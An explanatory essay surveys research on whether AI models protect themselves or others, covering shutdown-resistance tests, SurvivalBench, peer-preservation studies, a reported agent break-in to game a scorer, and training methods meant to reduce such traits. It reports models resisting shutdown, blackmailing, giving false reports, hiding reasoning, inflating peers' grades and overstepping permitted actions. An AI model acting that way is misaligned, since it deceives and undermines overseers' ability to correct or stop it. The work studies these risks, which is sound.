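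In another test, the models used their real names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but it accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement at least half the time, including models with weaker scores. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore come more from a habit of giving way than from good judgment.

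### A public answer and a secret one

Lu and colleagues tested what models would do to others to survive. In a small case study, four models acted as a company's financial manager under threat of dismissal for repeated losses. All four reported the two profitable years correctly. By the third year of losses, three of them reported a false profit in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five. The threat was present every year, so the false reports might have come only from a tendency to please the board.

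Lu and colleagues' larger test, SurvivalBench, has 1,000 cases in areas such as medicine and finance. In each, the model chooses between behaving ethically, which may lead to its shutdown, and protecting itself in a way that may harm people. They asked 20 models to give a "superficial thought" for users to see and an "inner thought" that would stay hidden and guide the model's real actions.

The public and hidden answers often differed. GPT-5 Chat chose to protect itself in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. Grok 4 did so in 2.7% and 68.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 rarely chose self-protection in either, but it also refused to answer about a third of the cases. One Qwen model showed the reverse pattern, choosing self-protection in about 25% of public answers and 1% of hidden ones.

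The request for a hidden thought probably caused much of this difference. Machines with secret plans are common in fiction, and the prompt encourages the model to write like one. Lu and colleagues' results support this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B chose the harmful option in 4% of cases when asked for a single thought, but in 46% of its hidden answers. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 8% and 26%. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out what a model really thinks.

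They also identified a pattern in three small models' internal activity that was stronger when the models chose to protect themselves. Strengthening this pattern made harmful choices more common, and weakening it made them rarer. This could help developers detect or reduce the behavior. But a model would need a pattern like this even to write a convincing character who wants to survive, so the pattern doesn't show that the model has a drive of its own.

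### Food, poison and a hospital's electricity

Two simulations from 2025 let models help or harm others. Masumori and Ikegami put agents on a grid where they lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. In the prompt, the researchers told agents they could share energy or kill each other for it, but gave them no goal. In the harshest version, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere.

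GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and never shared, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83% and never attacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half of their trials, and the other four models never attacked and rarely shared. If models inherit both drives from similar text, something else, presumably their later training, strongly affects which drive they act on.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o may have a real survival instinct, because it attacked less when nothing real seemed to be at stake. The added sentence may equally have changed the kind of story GPT-4o was continuing, from a desperate struggle to a friendly game.

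The samples were also small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

In another of their tests, agents had to fetch a treasure by crossing poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4o went ahead in only a third of trials, but it always did when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead, but on average they got about half as far as on the safe path, probably because they died on the way. GPT-4o's caution isn't clear evidence of a survival instinct, because even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have no reason to set out if it expected to die before reaching it.

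In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) set survival against human welfare. Four copies of a model each needed one unit of power per turn to survive for 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid for ten units at a time. According to the prompt, the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and tapping it was forbidden because it harmed people.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Gemini 1.5 model almost never tapped the grid, even when power was scarce. Qwen-2.5-72B tapped it about 31 times per run when power was scarce, or nearly eight times per agent. Two taps would have been more than enough for an agent to survive. Qwen still tapped the grid about 20 times per run when every agent started with all the power it needed, so most of its tapping looks like hoarding rather than an attempt to survive.

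The agents hardly ever gave each other power either. None of the 11 models showed any real cooperation, although in the scarce condition all four agents could have survived by sharing the battery equally.

Mohammadi and Yavari then added a simple imitation of guilt. After an agent tapped the grid, its next prompt could include a line saying that it felt guilty and had an impulse to put things right. This line and a similar message of satisfaction after helpful acts cut Qwen's use of the grid under scarcity from 60% of turns to 13%. Some agents apologized and gave away power. The agents had evidently learned from human text how a guilty person behaves, but they didn't act that way until the prompt described the feeling.

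### Why a model might resist shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. People have offered at least four explanations for such behavior, and each predicts that something different would stop it:

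| Possible cause | What should stop the resistance |
|---|---|
| An urge to continue | Assuring the model that it will keep running |
| Wanting to finish the task | Letting it finish first |
| Ambiguous instructions | Stating which instruction takes priority |
| Role-play from fiction | Removing cues that suggest a story or a puzzle |

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested several of these predictions on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setup. With the original instructions, the model complied immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers counted any other action as a failure, even if the model was trying to submit its answers early. When the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, immediate compliance rose to 84%.

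The researchers then found that in each of the remaining runs, the model had written in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or at least save its work. They rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time they told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which should have provoked any urge to continue existing. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of their runs with each version. When the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time, even under the original instructions.

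These results fit the second and third explanations in the table much better than the first, and the fourth may also have contributed. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Failures were less common after an explicit warning, and 89% of them included a similar question.

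The evidence doesn't rule out a weak urge to continue. If a model resisted in 0.03% of cases, 1,000 runs would probably miss it. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without ending it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's instructions and confirmed that they worked less well than its own, which shows how much the exact wording matters. Palisade itself attributed the behavior to unfinished tasks in a later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Surprisingly, models in that study were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

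One commenter on Google DeepMind's post rejected "ambiguity" as the diagnosis, arguing that the models recognize that staying on helps them reach their goals, as instrumental convergence predicts, but currently give explicit instructions more weight. This reasoning will probably grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and designers can't write instructions against every harmful action that might help with a task. Another commenter replied by distinguishing resistance that serves the current task from a preference for survival that persists across tasks. The experiment provides no evidence of a persistent preference.

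Both are right, and the distinction matters for comparing the two drives. The results count against a terminal wish to survive in these models, but they support a weak form of instrumental self-protection that one clear sentence can override. Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the company's researchers looked at earlier tests in which models had tried blackmail to avoid shutdown. The risk of such behavior fell to almost nothing without prompts stressing how important the goal was.

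Lu and colleagues found the same effect in the other direction. Qwen3-8B chose the harmful option in 8% of cases, but in 46% when it was told that its mission mattered most and that it would be useless once shut down. Praise for its value to society raised the figure only to 15%.

Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions can't explain every case, though. The models in Migliarini and colleagues' scenarios had no task to finish, and one version of Qwen3-30B still favored itself in 32% of scenarios after being explicitly told to accept replacement. That model may have been playing its assigned role of an established system defending its position, but a reluctance to be replaced would produce the same answers.

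### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would protect another AI system. The researchers gave eight models routine work at a fictional company, such as grading the other system or managing the server that held its files. If the model did the work faithfully, the company would shut the other system down. The model could learn from company records or its own notes how well the two had worked together, but nobody asked it to protect the other system.

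All eight models sometimes protected a peer from shutdown. They inflated grades, interfered with the shutdown or moved the peer's files to safety, and some did so mainly when they thought nobody was watching. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash blocked the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly instead, refusing to do the work, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

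Models protected cooperative peers most, but also protected peers that had been uncooperative to some extent. They also protected themselves more when they had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it was alone and 31% when it had a peer. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash raised the concern that its peer would "lose its partner". This resembles the care robot that objects, for the old man's sake, to being unplugged, so some of the apparent self-protection in these tests may be a form of concern for the peer.

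An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, ran 50 trials per condition on five of the models and confirmed that they favored cooperative peers in most scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because Google had changed the model between the two studies. The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

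### Whether this is concern

Potter and colleagues don't know why models do this. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that they suggest models may be copying how people protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. They also suggest "AI solidarity" as a possible explanation. Kahn adds that the models may be role-playing, or that safety training may have taught them not to harm people and they apply the lesson too widely.

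The replication tested the idea of solidarity by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. Across four models, the rates of protection for the human and the AI didn't differ significantly. This counts against solidarity among AIs and fits poorly with Millidge's spillover, which predicts more empathy for those who resemble the learner. A broad rule against causing harm explains the result better, and so does imitation, because human text contains many examples of managers giving struggling colleagues kinder reviews than their work deserves.

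Neither explanation requires the model to care about the peer for its own sake. Researchers could test whether it does by telling it that the company has stored the peer safely and will restart it next week. A model that cares about the peer's survival should then grade honestly, while one acting out loyalty to a colleague might still inflate the grade. Researchers could also repeat Google DeepMind's test and tell the model that honest grading takes priority over the peer's survival. If that ended the behavior, peer-preservation would be as weak as the self-protection in the shutdown experiments.

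The models' reasoning only partly explains why they protect peers. In 99% of the runs the replication examined in which Kimi K2.5 moved a peer's files against instructions, the model had noted the conflict and given a reason for going ahead, so it wasn't simply confused about its instructions. But more reasoning made peer-preservation more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, so neither carelessness nor careful planning alone explains the behavior across models.

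The replication also tested when the behavior appears in training. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the total rate stayed about the same through three stages of training after the initial imitation of text, but the model became less likely to move a peer's files and more likely to behave differently when monitored. The first of these stages already includes examples of how an assistant should behave, and the model couldn't use tools before that stage, so the test can't show whether the tendency came from the text it first learned to imitate.

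Gemini 3 Pro rarely disabled its own shutdown when alone, but moved a peer's files to safety in up to 97% of trials. Whatever its cause, this peer-preservation is a problem for the idea that models readily develop self-protection but hardly any concern for others. The two acts are different, so the figures don't measure how much more the model protected its peer than itself. Rundong Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* treats protecting peers as a third stage, after resisting changes to preferences and resorting to blackmail when threatened. These stages are a way of organizing the findings and don't show that models have to acquire self-protection first.

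The models also gave up little to help their peers. A model loses nothing by inflating a grade, whereas an agent in Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation had to hand over power that it needed itself, and almost none did. Those agents also had no record of past cooperation. In a fair comparison, a model would have the same history with its peer and would have to choose between its own shutdown and the peer's.

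Peer-preservation isn't the kind of concern developers hope for, either. The models protected another model by misleading the people they worked for, who might have had good reasons to shut it down. An assistant that won't report another model's failures is a poor safeguard in a hospital, even if its motives are kind.

### What agents wanted in a real incident

Outside such tests, investigators have found more evidence of models pursuing their tasks too hard than of models trying to survive. Rogelberg mentions that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems and found 698 cases, or about 0.4%, in which a system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively. That category is much broader than self-protection.

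The most detailed evidence about motives comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

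Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They still tried to get a passing score, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They also looked for ways to mislead the evaluation. This behavior fits the explanation that models resist obstacles to finish a task, and we would expect it from training that rewards finished tasks. OpenAI described the main model involved as highly persistent. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it names.

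The agents also helped each other. Some joined experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help what they called the "collective". Others warned newcomers away from information that they thought would disqualify them. Most of the agents were looking for a general way to fool the scorer, so helping the group was often also the best way to help themselves, even though it looks like concern for others.

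The agents that took the greatest risks are harder to explain this way. Some had seen the information and believed it had ruined their chances, yet they still took part in experiments for the group's benefit. They may have had little left to lose, or hoped the group would find a way to rescue their scores too. We can't tell from the transcripts which explanation is right, because METR's team had to rely heavily on AI tools to analyze so much material, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives it.

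## Training models to protect themselves or to care about others

Tests of released models rarely show how a habit arose, but researchers who train a habit into a model can compare the model before and after training. De la Fuente and Conmy came closest to doing this for both drives. They fine-tuned copies of the small model Qwen3.5-4B to care about animals or to want to keep running.

### Two traits in one small model

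For each trait, they started from a short statement of principles. The animal statement said that moral consideration should depend on a creature's capacity to suffer, and that a model should give shrimp and insects some consideration even if it isn't sure they can suffer. The self-preservation statement said the model's continued operation was a central value. It said the model should argue against shutdown or replacement when the subject came up, but should admit its conflict of interest and accept that people make the final decision.

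A larger model, GPT-4.1, answered about 500 invented questions according to each statement. The researchers then made two further versions of every answer:

| Version | How it differs | Is there a good reason to kill a harmless spider? | Do you want to keep answering questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | GPT-4.1's first answer | No, move it outside, since it may be able to suffer | Yes, so that I can build on what I know about you |
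| Rewrite | Spells out the reasons more fully | No, move it outside, since harming a creature that may have experiences is hard to justify | Yes, I strongly value continuing, and ending my operation would lose our shared history |
| Stripped | Similar advice for ordinary practical reasons | No, move it outside, since that avoids a mess | Staying active is useful, since ending operation would interrupt projects |

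Training on answers with more explicit reasons strengthened both traits. Models trained on the one-shot or rewritten answers showed more concern for animals than the untrained model or the one trained on stripped answers. The rewritten answers increased self-preservation the most. But the stripped answers about shutdown still argued for keeping the system on, so the self-preservation comparison is only between stronger and weaker reasons.

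In a follow-up, the researchers varied which model rewrote the answers. Concern for animals averaged 2.03 out of 5 when GPT-4.1 rewrote them and 1.65 when Qwen3.6-27B did. Self-preservation averaged 7.6 out of 10 when Qwen3.6-27B rewrote the answers and 7.7 when the small model rewrote them itself.

The scores don't show that self-preservation took hold more strongly. Of the 200 prompts that tested concern for animals, 60 were about coding or factual questions, where a well-trained model shouldn't bring up animals at all. A model that scored 0 on those and 5 on the rest would average only 3.5. By contrast, all 36 self-preservation conversations were about shutdown, replacement or something similar. A model could also score highly in them without doing much. In one, the model worked at a university help desk, and the user asked for a short note about an account migration. The model repeatedly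 recommended that the university keep it available, and the judge gave it an 8, although it neither refused the request nor deceived anyone.

In the main experiment, the model also got about 12 times as much training on concern for animals as on self-preservation. It went through 2,500 examples about animals 20 times each, and 1,362 examples about self-preservation three times each. The researchers built the two setups at different stages of the project and weren't looking for the smallest amount of training that would work, so this difference doesn't show that self-preservation is easier to instill. It would be good evidence if they had needed that much more training to make concern for animals equally strong.

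Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, so this side effect can be compared directly. The untrained model answered about 73% of the questions correctly. When the model rewrote the training answers itself, accuracy fell to 67% for the copy trained to care about animals and 69% for the copy trained to want to keep running. When GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote them, it fell to between 57% and 60%. The loss of accuracy therefore depended much more on which model rewrote the answers than on which trait they taught.

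In another experiment, they trained a different small model to box its final answers to math problems, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions. It did so about 10% of the time after training on examples alone, and about 94% of the time when each training answer began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer. But the figure also rose, to 62.5%, when the opening statement was only that the question came from a larger set of problems, which the researchers can't explain. Some of the benefit of adding reasons to the other two traits may likewise have little to do with what the reasons are.

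### Self-protection from a definition of "I"

The answers about shutdown trained the model to value its own survival. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether self-protection would appear even without preferences in the training data. They fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, the numbers set during training. Other versions learned that they were a single running process, a whole family of related models, a goal or a set of preferences.

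Each version trained on 1,200 dialogues, which also covered when the thing called "I" would stop existing. Another AI model checked that no dialogue expressed or implied a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things permanently while leaving the others alone. The change would make no difference to how well the system worked. Every version rejected the proposal more often than the untrained models did if it would end what the version had learned to call "I":

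| What "I" refers to | Change in how often models refused to let it end |
|---|---|
| The running process | +52 percentage points |
| The weights | +45 |
| The model family | +27 |
| The preferences | +24 |
| The goal | +8 |

The models didn't become more resistant to change in general. Each version also considered proposals to end the four things it didn't identify with, and in 14 of these 20 comparisons, it rejected the proposals less often than before. Models that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to object to losing any of the other four things. In another test, only three of the five things could carry over to a new deployment. Models that identified with their weights ranked the weights first 74 points more often than before.

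This strongly supports the emergence reading of the claim, that self-protection appears without anyone asking for it. But the wish to survive probably came from human writing, not from the definitions. If so, the training only applied an existing habit to a new target, which would also explain why objections to other changes tended to decrease.

Models that identified with something that can exist in many places were also quite willing to be shut down under the right conditions. Hao and Ho proposed deleting the current system and giving its work to a replacement. Models that identified with their weights approved in 74% of cases when the replacement was an exact copy, but in only 18% when it was an unrelated model. The untrained models approved in 47% and 58% of cases. Models that identified with a single running process almost always refused, since no replacement could preserve that process.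 This pattern matches what Hamilton's rule predicts for clones.

Models that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences were also more likely to approve a proposal to copy the current system for no practical benefit. They approved 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the untrained models. When given the chance to configure a more capable successor, the untrained models almost always made it follow the human operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases. This largely matches Salib's prediction that a machine would accept a successor if it could pass on its goals.

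All of these results come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations. No model could copy itself or stop a deletion, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

### Other side effects

Training a model to say that it is conscious can have similar effects. In work that Hao and Ho describe, Chua and colleagues (2026, *The consciousness cluster*) trained a variety of models to claim to be conscious. The models then expressed preferences about shutdown, the deletion of their weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy. This result is less surprising than Hao and Ho's, because people usually treat consciousness as a reason to care what happens to something, so a model that claims to be conscious is playing a character that has something to lose.

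In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on over a thousand examples of reward gaming in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem that satisfied the grader's criteria but not the spirit of the request. The training had nothing to do with the model's nature, but afterward GPT-4.1 tried to protect itself by evading shutdown in tests. It also gave users dangerous advice, such as encouraging someone to poison her husband.

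The same training therefore increased self-protection and reduced concern for others, although the examples showed neither. The model may have learned to play a dishonest character, and dishonest machines in fiction tend to resist being switched off and to harm people. This explanation is simpler than an asymmetry between the two drives. If it is right, teaching a model to play a better character should move both drives in the opposite direction.

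### Teaching reasons for good behavior

In fictional tests, earlier models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sometimes blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, and that no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, full report) traces most of the blackmail to the text the model learned to predict before its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When a test gave the model tools and threatened it with shutdown, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test about sabotaging research, it misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This supports the view that language models inherit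 self-protection from human writing.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three scenarios, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations lowered its average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

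A much smaller set of examples worked about as well, even though the AI in them was never under threat. In each example, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave advice. Before training, Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

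Millidge describes spillover from a learner's own situation to someone else's. Here the effect ran the other way, and learning to advise other people about their dilemmas changed what the model did in its own. That suggests the model applies some of the same ideas about right and wrong to itself and to others, so training it on one kind of situation can affect what it does in the other.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and showed how a character managed self-criticism or set boundaries.

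It isn't clear that any of this produced concern for others. In a sample of reasoning after the training on advice, the model considers blackmailing an employee named Kyle over an affair and rejects the idea. It mentions his privacy, but writes mostly about its own integrity and the company's right to shut it down. A model would refuse whether it cared about Kyle or followed a principle against blackmail. The researchers could distinguish these motives by giving the model a chance to help Kyle when no principle required it.

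The work shows that self-protection can be easy to acquire and fairly easy to reduce, though some of the reduction may be narrower than the test scores suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

### Compassion that spreads from animals to people

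*Alignment midtraining for animals* gives better evidence that concern for others can appear where nobody trained it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand invented documents, many of which resembled reports from research institutions. The documents described how attention to welfare led to better results in many fields, without saying that anyone ought to care about animals.

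The model then answered 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning, and another model graded the moral reasoning in its answers. The answers met 77% of the criteria, while those from a copy trained on questions and compassionate answers met 40%. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, though, so the gap doesn't show that documents are a better way to teach compassion.

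None of the documents mentioned people, but the model also became more compassionate toward people than a copy trained on similar documents about urban density, and the difference lasted through further ordinary training. Its scores on tests of power-seeking and willingness to accept correction didn't change significantly, so there was no sign that its compassion made it resist correction, the way the care robot's might.

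The test of compassion toward people had only 15 questions, and the researchers ran many comparisons without adjusting for the possibility that some would appear significant by chance. Concern also spread only from one group to another, which is a smaller generalization than in Hao and Ho's models, whose training data expressed no preferences.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that descriptions of AI can increase a model's concern for others. In one experiment, they trained some models on documents saying that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other species. These models were noticeably more compassionate than models trained on animal welfare documents that never mentioned AI. However, the documents about AI named the trait they were meant to produce, which Hao and Ho avoided doing in their dialogues.

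A fairer comparison would adapt Hao and Ho's method. Researchers could teach a model that "I" refers to a household of the care robot and the old man, without saying that either matters. If the model then objected to plans that would harm him, a definition would have produced something like concern for him as easily as it produces self-protection. To test whether the model cared about him for his own sake, researchers could then teach it that "I" had never included him and see whether it still objected.

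### Training models to represent others as themselves

Some researchers have tried more directly to make models represent themselves and others in similar ways. They hope to preserve the overlap behind Millidge's spillover. Byrnes expects ordinary learning to stop that overlap from influencing decisions. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave language models a story in which the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. The object is in one of two rooms, and only the model knows which. When Bob asks, the model's answer counts as deceptive if it sends him to the room with the cheap object.

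To reduce deception, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one prompt, the model wants to steal the object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Each prompt produces a pattern of activity in the model's network, which is a long list of numbers. Training reduces the difference between the two lists:

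loss = average of (number for self − number for Bob)²

Suppose the lists have only two numbers each, 1 and 3 for the model itself and 2 and 1 for Bob. The squared differences are 1 and 4, and the loss is their average, 2.5. If training changes Bob's numbers to 1 and 2, the loss falls to 0.5. The researchers applied this loss to one layer of each network.

Deception fell sharply in all three models after training. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, deceived Bob in 74% of cases before training and 17% afterward. A model with 27 billion parameters went from 100% to 9%, and one with 78 billion went from 100% to 3%. Simply asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The two larger models also stopped deceiving Bob in a new story about a treasure hunt, but the smallest still deceived him almost every time.

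The larger models might do well on the new stories just by always naming the location of the valuable object, since these stories also involve one. A thief choosing a room for itself would pick the one with the expensive object, so training the model to treat Bob's prompt the same way teaches it to name that room to Bob, which is also the honest answer. Researchers could test this explanation by having Bob look for the cheap object instead.

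Carauleanu and colleagues themselves also warn that a model might learn to deceive itself, or treat the paired prompts alike without changing more generally. It might also lose distinctions between itself and others that it needs. To test for this, they asked each model where Bob would think an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Two models still always answered correctly, and the largest did so 95% of the time. All of their tests used simple situations.

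Even if the method makes models honest, they may not care about others. A model that truthfully tells a burglar where to find the valuables hasn't shown that it cares about him, and it isn't helping the owner. The method could also fail, as Empathic Deep Q-learning does, when others don't want what the learner wants.

A second experiment bears more directly on Byrnes's objection. In a simple game, a blue agent earned extra reward for luring a red agent into a trap. After training with a similar loss, the blue agent behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. The overlap therefore influenced its choices even though luring still earned extra reward, at least while the researchers kept applying the loss. If they had then removed the loss but kept rewarding the luring, they could have seen whether the agent went back to deceiving, as Byrnes would predict.

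### What later training erases

Developers rarely stop training a model once it behaves well, so a trait is of little use if later training removes it. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, some with extra training on the constitution and on good conduct, and then gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved than the others. According to Anthropic, this held for both admirable behavior and avoiding bad behavior.

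This was an easy test, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behavior. Training a model to write software or run a business might damage its character more. In separate work on using AI to correct such failures automatically, Anthropic says it didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Compassion for animals did worse under ordinary training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained both of their compassionate models further on general questions and answers that had nothing to do with animals:

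| Further examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 2,500 examples, the model trained on documents had lost most of its advantage, and after 5,000 it had essentially none. But both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, so fading compassion alone doesn't explain the last row. The test rewards careful reasoning, so general practice at answering questions may raise the score without making a model kinder. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the difference in format between the two kinds of training data played a part.

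The impermanence experiments concern a trait closer to self-protection. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to answer according to a philosophy of impermanence. De la Fuente and Conmy then measured how often the model killed someone or smuggled data out in staged scenarios designed to bring out self-interested misbehavior. Without this training, the model did so in 40% to 46% of cases on average. The rate was 10% to 12% for the version trained only on example answers and about 4% for the version also trained on documents.

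Further training on harmless examples then undid much more of the first version's improvement than the second's. The first version lost 88% of its improvement at its worst point, while the second lost 39%. If the impermanence training had cut misbehavior from 40% to 10%, for example, these losses would bring it back up to about 36% and 22%, respectively. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on science questions recovered, so a developer who checked only its abilities would have thought the extra training had only helped.

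The order of training made a large difference. In another set of runs, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed about 3,000 of the original model's own answers to everyday prompts into the impermanence training from the start, and misbehavior stayed at about 4%. In an earlier run, they added such answers only after the impermanence training, and misbehavior was about 41%, roughly where it was before any training. The runs differed in other ways, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it suggests that how long a trait lasts depends on when a developer teaches it, not only on what the trait is.

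None of these experiments compared how well self-protection and concern for others survive further training. Hao and Ho didn't test this for their models' attachment to a particular "I", so a few thousand ordinary training examples might remove that attachment too.

The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make, because de la Fuente and Conmy have released their fine-tuned models. Someone could train the copy that shows concern for animals and the copy that shows self-preservation on the same harmless examples, then measure what share of its gain each trait lost. For example, if concern for animals had risen from 1 to 2 and then fallen to 1.5, it would have lost half its gain, while self-preservation would have lost only a quarter if it had risen from 3 to 7 and then fallen to 6. Comparing shares would avoid much of the problem that the two scales have no common unit.

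The experimenter would first have to retrain both copies of the model with the same number of examples and repetitions. In the released versions, the copy that cares about animals had about 12 times as much training, which alone could make its trait last longer.

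## What designers could do if the difference is real

If someone runs the missing comparison and finds that self-protection takes fewer examples to instill than concern for others and lasts longer, a developer could train the self-protection out, use it as a foundation for empathy, work harder on concern for others, or pay a self-interested machine to behave well. People have proposed all four, but the proposals rely on different readings of the claim, so the same evidence can support one and count against another.

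### Leaving self-regard out

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule called "No other objectives". Under this rule, a model may pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec itself. OpenAI's examples of forbidden goals include self-preservation, evading shutdown and accumulating computing power, data or credentials. Neither users nor the businesses that build products on the model can override the rule.

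OpenAI makes an exception where self-preservation is strictly instrumental to following instructions. A model may keep a server running because its task requires it, but it must not value running for its own sake. The coffee robot would still have a reason to avoid trucks, so OpenAI limits this kind of self-preservation with other rules. The user and the model agree on a scope, such as which tools the model may use and how much it may spend. Every scope includes a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the model stops until somebody confirms a new scope. The model may not acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself without explicit authorization.

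Before an irreversible step, the model should also plan for being shut down halfway through, for example by making a backup. This seems to address a real problem. In Google DeepMind's shutdown tests, Gemini sometimes delayed to save its work, and a model that has already saved its work has less reason to delay.

The same rule restricts acting on concern for others. It forbids models to act as enforcers of morality, and OpenAI adds that they should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs them to. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but mustn't contact the colleague on its own. OpenAI therefore wants models that don't act independently on either self-regarding or other-regarding objectives, rather than models in which one replaces the other.

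OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026, and its description of the changes in *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention self-preservation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec is partly a target and that the company's models don't yet follow it perfectly.

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which encourages Claude to think about memory and continuity anew instead of assuming it feels about them as a human would. Under the constitution, Claude may object to being shut down or retrained, but it shouldn't resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of the models it releases for as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions. That promise should matter most to a model that identifies with its weights, and it presumably wouldn't reassure those of Hao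 and Ho's models that identified with a single running process.

Both companies' rules make sense if self-protection appears unless developers act against it. They can work only if the trait doesn't always come back after training. The impermanence experiments suggest that the timing and method of training affect how long the improvement lasts.

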